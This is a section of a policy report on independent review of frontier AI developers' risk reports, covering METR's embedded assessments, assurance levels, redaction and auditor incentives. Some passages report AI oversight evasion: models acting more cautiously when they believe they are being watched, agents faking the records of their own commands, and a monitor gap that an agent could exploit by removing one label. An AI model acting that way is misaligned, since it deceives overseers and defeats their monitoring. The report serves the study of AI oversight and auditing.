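Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and since April the Trust has had to approve the choice. Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies should not qualify. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic hopes to complete future outside reviews before the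 board's review, which would give the reviewers a better chance of influencing a decision.

The Trust had not asked for a review when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, as both The Next Web and Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out. METR reviewed parts of the report that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

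METR had much more access for its next review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, following a commitment it made in September. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such disagreements also matter because Anthropic's own judgement about a threshold can determine whether an outside review is compulsory.

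Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. In February the redacted passages had barely affected METR's conclusions, but by November readers had to rely far more on METR's judgement, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

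Some outsiders review Anthropic's claims without special access, so they can judge only what the company has published. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a public commentary on Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But it objects that Anthropic relied on very few experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and had apparently not asked an outsider to check its conclusion before release.

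### Which tests outsiders have applied

None of these assessments covered a developer's whole risk mapping. The table shows which tests of adequacy the three argument reviews, the industry assessment and the two embedded assessments each came closest to applying.

| Assessment | Tests applied | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Sufficiency; currency, for Opus 4.1 and similar later models | Misuse by people |
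| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Sufficiency; currency, for similar later models | Misuse by people |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Sufficiency; completeness within one chapter | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Frontier Risk Report | Sufficiency of security and monitoring against rogue deployments | Other harms |
| Three weeks at Anthropic | Connection and sufficiency of some monitors | Other safeguards |
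| Six days at OpenAI | Completeness, after an incident | Strength of the repaired safeguards |

Outside reviewers have paid the least attention to completeness. METR reviewed the automated-research chapter of Anthropic's February report in March and April 2026, and for part of that time the contractor platforms still lacked biological-weapons filters. METR stated that it had not reviewed the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, so this gap was outside its review. But a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the February report might have thought it had checked those chapters too.

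Outsiders have tested sufficiency most often, but without a stated risk tolerance they could only say whether they agreed with a phrase such as "very low". In the Opus 4.6 review, METR complained that Anthropic had not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same test results, and the report gave them no way to resolve it.

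The reviews also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview already existed when METR finished its work on the February chapter, and METR warned readers that its conclusion did not apply to that model. The November review came 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. METR's accompanying assessment partly made up for the delay by covering the situation in October.

METR took part in all six assessments in the table, so a pathway that METR doesn't think of may get no outside review. METR says that in the automated-research review it did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

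Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

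The six assessments also involved only four companies, a third of the twelve that METR counted with published safety frameworks in December 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators working inside the company.

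## How much access does an outside reviewer need?

How much access a reviewer needs depends on the claim being checked. Anyone can read a published mapping and notice that a well-known harm is missing, but confirming that a classifier runs everywhere the models do requires examining the developer's own systems. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments with very different kinds of access, from a copy of one internal report to a desk in the company's offices.

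### What each kind of access can show

Public documents are enough to find obvious gaps in a mapping, but they are often too vague to test whether it is sufficient. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence would also have been true if the factor were 1.2, so readers couldn't tell how close the company was to 2.

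A reviewer who tests a model through an interface, as customers use it, gets direct evidence about the model but little about the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. The worst harm may happen while the developer is still using the model internally, much depends on the developer's own controls, and the model may recognise the test. In an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, models gave slightly more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's staff. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

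A reviewer with confidential documents can see how the developer reached its conclusions, and may find that the attacks in a test were too weak. But records can be wrong even when the developer is honest. Charnock and colleagues note that the transcripts of the Hugging Face incident were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators read, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands.

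Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Staff may still hold back in front of outsiders or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

A reviewer with access to live systems can find flaws that no employee knows about. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR's researcher found that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could change one setting to remove the label and probably avoid the monitors. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

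| Access | Tests it helps with most | What a reviewer could conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Completeness and connection, on paper | A known harm is missing, or its mitigation cannot affect the pathway | Whether the company does what it describes |
| The model, through an interface | Sufficiency, for one version | Testers got dangerous help within three weeks | How the company uses and controls its other models |
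| Confidential documents | Sufficiency and connection | The evidence does not support a "very low" rating | Whether the records are accurate and complete |
| Staff interviews | Completeness and connection | Alerts go to someone who cannot stop a run | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Live internal systems | Connection, sufficiency and currency | Today's monitors miss a certain kind of agent | The state of systems the reviewer did not examine |

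Even a reviewer with access to live systems can overlook one that nobody mentions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an auditor may correctly find that a company's main product is safe but never see a riskier system elsewhere. Anthropic's contractor platforms were an example of such a system. An auditor can look for missing systems by comparing the company's total use of computing power with the amount its known systems use. This comparison is technically difficult and might not reveal a small system.

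### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Main access | Time and rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of the company's statements about itself | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
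| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs and data; computing records; safety cases; staff from several departments | Months at least; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models; any system, process or decision; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
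| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide a training run. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for parties that expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China if they had to verify an agreement on AI safety.

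Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer because it is feasible now and gives better evidence than self-assessment. But an AAL-1 audit covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company. They therefore recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers of the most capable models. This group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

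This is a sensible compromise as long as the main danger is carelessness. The known failures, such as the contractor platforms and the badly worded staff survey, look like mistakes, and an AAL-2 auditor could have found either. The fact that they look like mistakes is weak evidence that developers are honest, because successful deception would not have been discovered. The cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, may also be too low. METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 on AI analysis alone during their short investigation at OpenAI.

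### Designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any part of the developer's safety work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and model alignment |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and a reason for every refusal |
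| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, on top of the continuous work |
| Terms | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
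| Escalation | No set procedure, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

The recommended scope is a narrow minimum. It leaves out safeguards against misuse, so evaluators could do everything on the list without checking any biological-weapons filters. Narrow audits have failed before. In 2021 New York City required audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

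A fixed review period makes costs predictable and lets both sides plan, but evaluators may run out of time or avoid an unexpected problem that would delay them. Continuous review gives more lasting assurance because reviewers can watch a repair and test whether it still works a month later. American nuclear regulators already station at least two inspectors at every plant. But continuous reviewers may become too friendly with the people they review. To counter this, Charnock et al. would have the reviewers' colleagues outside the company check the findings.

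Timing matters more when a review is not continuous. A developer that can choose the date may invite reviewers only when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits show ordinary conditions more accurately, but the developer still has to provide laptops, supervisors and staff to interview at short notice. Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after important events, as a temporary substitute for continuous review.

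Without an escalation procedure, a developer can ignore what reviewers find. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of METR finding it, but METR's public account doesn't describe a procedure for handling a refusal. As a later step, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They admit that this may make developers less willing to take part voluntarily.

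### What the two companies promised and did

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access the same day. Six days later more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for several evaluation organisations at each company, full editorial control for evaluators, and openness about the access they get.

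Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported in October that the company had given the six equipment and workspace. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Their access is similar to AAL-2, though a team of six cannot cover the whole company.

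OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's own alignment tests. METR's first assessment will concentrate on a single large training run, although METR can set its own priorities within it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The programme also falls short of the continuous review that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

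The limits on Apollo's access affect what it can conclude. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. One claim under review at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single clear case would refute it, even if Apollo saw only a small part of the records, but Apollo would have to search most of them to support it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

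### Developers' objections

Evaluators working in a developer's office may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their review, which could expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, permissions limited to the task, logs of evaluators' activity and checks on any material that leaves the building. Evaluators could also accept a cooling-off period before working for a competitor. Employees can often move to a competitor directly, so evaluators may be a smaller risk than employees. On-site work can also be safer than remote testing, which often requires developers to expose access credentials over the internet. The security precautions slow the review and make evaluators harder to recruit, and a developer that controls evaluators' notes could use that control to obstruct them.

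Legal exposure is harder to remove. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise demand an evaluator's findings. Evaluators can agree to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. A contract could also let the developer withdraw before publication, but the developer could then suppress the worst findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers must bear much of this risk, because a review that could never reveal wrongdoing would give no assurance. But while reviews remain voluntary, a developer can avoid the risk entirely by refusing them.

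Staff time is the weakest of the three objections. Employees must vet evaluators, set up their access and answer questions, but they do much the same for every new colleague. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some of this work. Shorter reviews or smaller teams would save more, but they would also miss more. The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and each review takes staff away from other research. For comparison, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

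### What the public gets to read

Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The categories are reasonable, but "commercially sensitive" is broad enough to cover most evidence about how fast a company is improving its models. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction would be a political and commercial matter, not a technical one.

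A case of the kind she was concerned about arose within three months. The British House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic why it had redacted METR's report on the acceleration of its research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to show even to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

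Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns in interviews with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned a group of agents that nobody monitors and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would need to find those agents in the records before it could report them, and it might not have access to those records.

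METR and Apollo both have the right to disclose that redactions matter, which protects readers from false confidence but doesn't help them judge the hidden evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of a report. The board, the responsible executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text, while the public would get a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Under their proposal, auditors would also document their work so that others with the same access could repeat the main steps. For METR's report on Anthropic, a second evaluator could check the hidden evidence without publishing it, which would address part of the committee's concern.

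### When a finding expires

An audit finding describes a company's systems as they were during the audit. As an invented example, suppose a company changes its monitoring ten times a month, and each change has an independent 2% chance of opening a serious gap. The chance that no gap has opened is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, after one month, 55% after three months and 9% after a year. A year-old finding would then be almost no evidence of whether the monitors still work, though it might still accurately describe who can approve a release.

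Brundage and colleagues therefore propose reviewing things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously check the settings that change fastest. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. If one of these conditions changed, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed it.

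The changes in this table should reopen at least part of a review. Most come from lists by Brundage and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues.

| Change | Why the old finding may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A large gain in capability, or much more computing power for each task | The model may succeed at a step it used to fail | Sufficiency |
| New tools or permissions for agents | Agents can reach systems that the pathway did not include | Completeness, connection |
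| A different filter, or a looser setting on an old one | The measured blocking rate belongs to another safeguard | Sufficiency |
| A new platform or group of users | The safeguards may not run there | Completeness, connection |
| A serious incident, or evidence that a control failed | An assumption behind the finding was wrong | All four, for the affected pathways |

Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to reopen a review. If every adjustment did, auditors would never finish one, but a developer that chose the threshold itself could set it too high. An auditor could reduce the problem by recording, with each finding, the margin by which the safeguard passed. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts when the tolerance requires 80% can undergo more change before it fails than one that blocks 81%.

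Triggers also depend on the developer to notice a change and report it, so a finding needs a fixed expiry date as well. A trigger would have been little use during the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the company did not regard those platforms as a risk. If findings had expired every three months, auditors would have had to check the filters three times in that period, provided the platforms were within the audit's scope.

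## Who should choose, pay and supervise the reviewers?

A developer that has to renew its audit findings every three months can decide each time whether to rehire the same auditor. An auditor who reports a serious gap may lose that client, and other developers may hear of it and hire a more lenient one. This pressure can affect the result even if the auditor never lies, because the auditor can run fewer tests or accept the company's own definition of a serious risk. AI developers currently choose most of their own reviewers, though at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice.

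### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court responded to the perceived failure of government inspections by requiring highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 per audit, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

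In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They put a random half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

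Where plants chose their auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to pollute less because the regulator, which could close them or disconnect their electricity, now had credible reports.

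Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that had not chosen them. Attracting dishonest firms was therefore not the old system's only problem. Likewise, an AI developer does not resolve the conflict of interest by hiring evaluators of good character.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody repeated the checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, auditors would keep skipping them.

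The analogy with AI is weakest for repeat checks. An engineer can return to the same chimney, measure the same gas and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody can measure whether a risk is "very low". A second AI evaluator could still repeat parts of a review, such as attacking a filter or searching for platforms where it does not run.

The checks would also have to cover a larger share of reviews. A Gujarat audit team could cover 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and inspectors revisited a random fifth of plants, its chance of escaping detection would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. For an AI evaluator that reviewed three developers a year, the chance would be 0.8³, or 51%. To get that down to 4%, a supervisor would have to recheck about two-thirds of the reviews.

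### An adviser who did not read the reports

Independence from the company under review does not help if the reviewer neglects the work. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

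*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the official inquiry into the crash, found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" while giving the impression that the work was complete. One of these was the fire hazard from a hot-air duct that almost certainly ignited the fuel. The ministry's team, which had not read BAE's reports carefully, later rated this hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports.

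QinetiQ's customer was the ministry, so it did not need to please BAE. But the ministry's own team had finished the safety case, and those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. In December 2009, seven weeks after his report came out, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent authority for military airworthiness.

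A supervisor of AI auditors could copy two requirements from the Nimrod case: reviewers list the documents they have read, and nobody signs while a serious hazard remains open. But the Nimrod's design flaws had been there to find for years, whereas a developer's systems keep changing after the review. AI models also lack a 30-year record that could make reviewers complacent, though METR also inferred safety from past use, more carefully, when it relied partly on months of uneventful public use.

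### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after concealing large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while also selling it consulting services. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to a client and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, the PCAOB also decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

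Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator testified that companies should be forced to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

An inspectorate of this kind is well suited to catching negligence like QinetiQ's, because an inspector who opens the auditor's files can see that nobody read the reports. Leniency in matters of judgement is harder to prove, and it would be harder still in AI, where inspectors have no equivalent of accounting standards to compare an auditor's work against. Missing money also tends to be discovered eventually, whereas a catastrophe with a true chance of 5% a year probably won't happen in the year after an auditor calls the risk negligible.

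### Auditing platforms' risk assessments

The closest existing parallel to an audit of a risk mapping is the audit required by the European Union's Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as illegal content and harm to children, and act to reduce them. Each company must also hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has met these and its other duties under the Act.

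Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 and found that most opinions on risk assessment and mitigation were "positive" or "positive with comments". For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors withheld an opinion because the European Commission was already investigating. They argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen, though Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. FTI Consulting, a firm outside the Big Four, gave the only negative opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, in its audit of X (formerly Twitter).

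The overall results improved in the second round, but this did not reflect better risk assessments, at least on threats to elections. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, reports that positive opinions across all the law's duties rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The European Partnership for Democracy compared the risk assessments from the same two rounds and found no meaningful change in how platforms describe and address threats to elections.

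The auditors' methods help to explain this. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, shows that EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation. EY audited Facebook against the text of the law, adding Meta's own definitions of some vague terms. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year. In its audit of YouTube, EY also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the algorithms, though recommending videos is an obvious way for a platform to spread harm. On risk assessment, most auditors did a compliance audit, checking that the company had a process and had documented it, although the duty calls for an adequacy review.

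Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that, without a common standard, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it. When FTI audited X, it criticised the company for treating one policy purely as a safeguard. The policy leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI wanted X to also assess the risk from leaving them up. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its risk duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

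FTI has been equally critical of Pornhub. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, and that Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age. A commercial auditor can evidently criticise the company that pays it, but can't make the company act.

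The European Commission can penalise online platforms for inadequate risk assessments. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, and ordered it to act, according to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). AliExpress's first auditor had withheld an opinion on these duties. The failures involved inadequate staffing and the effects of AliExpress's own recommendations and advertising, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). The Commission also fined Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment was "not grounded in solid evidence", according to Brussels Signal's *Temu fined €200 million over sale of illegal goods* (2026).

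Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive audit in the second round. A few months later, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat's risk assessment lacked objective and thorough methods, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found Stripchat in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The audit and the investigation may have covered different duties or periods, which weakens the evidence against the auditor.

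A Commission official called the first round of audits largely a success and noted that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). The auditors also had no settled benchmarks for a new kind of duty. That is a fair excuse for caution in the first year, but it doesn't justify withholding an opinion where a regulator already suspects a problem.

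This task would be harder for AI auditors. Anyone can look for counterfeit goods on AliExpress, so the Commission could investigate without relying on the auditor. Outsiders can't inspect the agents inside a developer's test environment, so a regulator would have much less evidence if the auditor didn't mention them. Some of the European rules now apply directly to an AI company, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the resulting audits will concern a service open to the public and are unlikely to reach those internal agents.

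### Five kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial auditors | Good on records and controls, mostly untested on frontier models | Poor while the client chooses and pays | Large | An adverse opinion |
| Non-profit evaluators | Best on testing models and monitoring | Better, but they need the developer's permission to enter | Very small | Publication |
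| Government institutes | Good, especially where secret intelligence matters | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Small | Little while testing is voluntary |
| Insurers | Good on pricing familiar risks | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Dependent on hired specialists | A higher premium or no cover |
| A regulator's inspectors | Still to be recruited | As for government institutes | Small at first | Orders, fines and compulsory access |

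The best argument for commercial auditors is that a market can grow faster than a public agency. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a competitive market of licensed "independent verification organisations", in which separate bodies would build a system, test it and set the standard. Fathom wants these organisations to examine the models with their own methods, rather than check paperwork as the European auditors did. But if developers choose among them, competition may reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat.

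Non-profit evaluators have a record of finding problems. METR's staff exposed Anthropic's flawed employee survey and got past the company's monitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that institutions committed to the public interest should do the evaluating, and suggests pairing RAND's knowledge of national security with a civil-rights group's expertise. It also notes that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Non-profit status doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, because a developer can reward an evaluator with access instead of money. Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot shows how easily a company can withdraw some of that access.

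The strongest argument for government institutes is consistency with other industries. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* observes that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and proposes the same for powerful AI models. The obvious government candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but Third Way considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment.

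Insurers have money at stake, which gives them a reason to want accurate risk assessments. That reason is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer with $10 billion to lose covers a developer that has a 1% chance per year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion a year for the world but only $100 million for the insurer. Insurers also need someone else to do the technical work, so they are more likely to buy reviews than to conduct them. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the proposed FRONTIER Act argues that a market for this insurance can hardly emerge until insurers have a trusted outside assessment to rely on.

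A regulator's inspectors would have what FTI lacked at X and Pornhub. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the US Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. Gujarat is also a warning about public inspection, because the court turned to private auditors when public inspection seemed to have failed. But Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, whereas only about a dozen companies develop frontier models. The harder problem for an AI regulator is paying public salaries and still hiring inspectors who understand the models.

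Dividing the work looks better than giving it all to any one of the five. Specialist evaluators can test the models and safeguards, and accountants can check access logs and approvals, as long as a public body assigns the work and can act on the results.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Accreditation alone would achieve little. Gujarat's auditors were certified, but the threat of losing their certificates did not keep their reports honest until somebody repeated the measurements. The supervisor would also have to be willing to revoke accreditation, even when few reviewers are available. If only two organisations can assess biological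 risks, suspending one leaves developers with no choice of reviewer and the supervisor with nowhere to get a second opinion.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The obvious model is a pool, which developers could fund through a levy. At $1 million per AAL-2 audit, their lowest estimate, auditing twelve developers once a year would cost $12 million a year. That is most of CAISI's budget but very little for the developers. Assigning evaluators is harder, because a random draw could send a virologist to inspect agent monitoring. The pool's managers would have to match evaluators to subjects first and draw lots only where several qualify. A developer could object to an evaluator on security grounds but should not choose the replacement.

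Even with pooled payment, reviewers may be tempted by the prospect of a well-paid job at the company they review. Cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors address this temptation, but they also shrink an already small supply of experts, many of whom learned the subject at a developer. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage was OpenAI's policy chief before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes audits. A ban on reviewing one's former employer would exclude far fewer experts than a ban on reviewing any developer.

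Liability protection could cover the auditor or the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. If Albert is right about why the platform auditors withheld their opinions, this protection should make auditors more willing to give them. The conditions are essential because unconditional protection would also cover an auditor who signs off on a risk mapping without reading it.

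Giving the developer legal protection is much riskier. Fathom would offer companies that volunteer for verification "legal clarity" as well as a trusted signal. A certificate that helps in court is useful to a developer even if it is inaccurate, so developers would have a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

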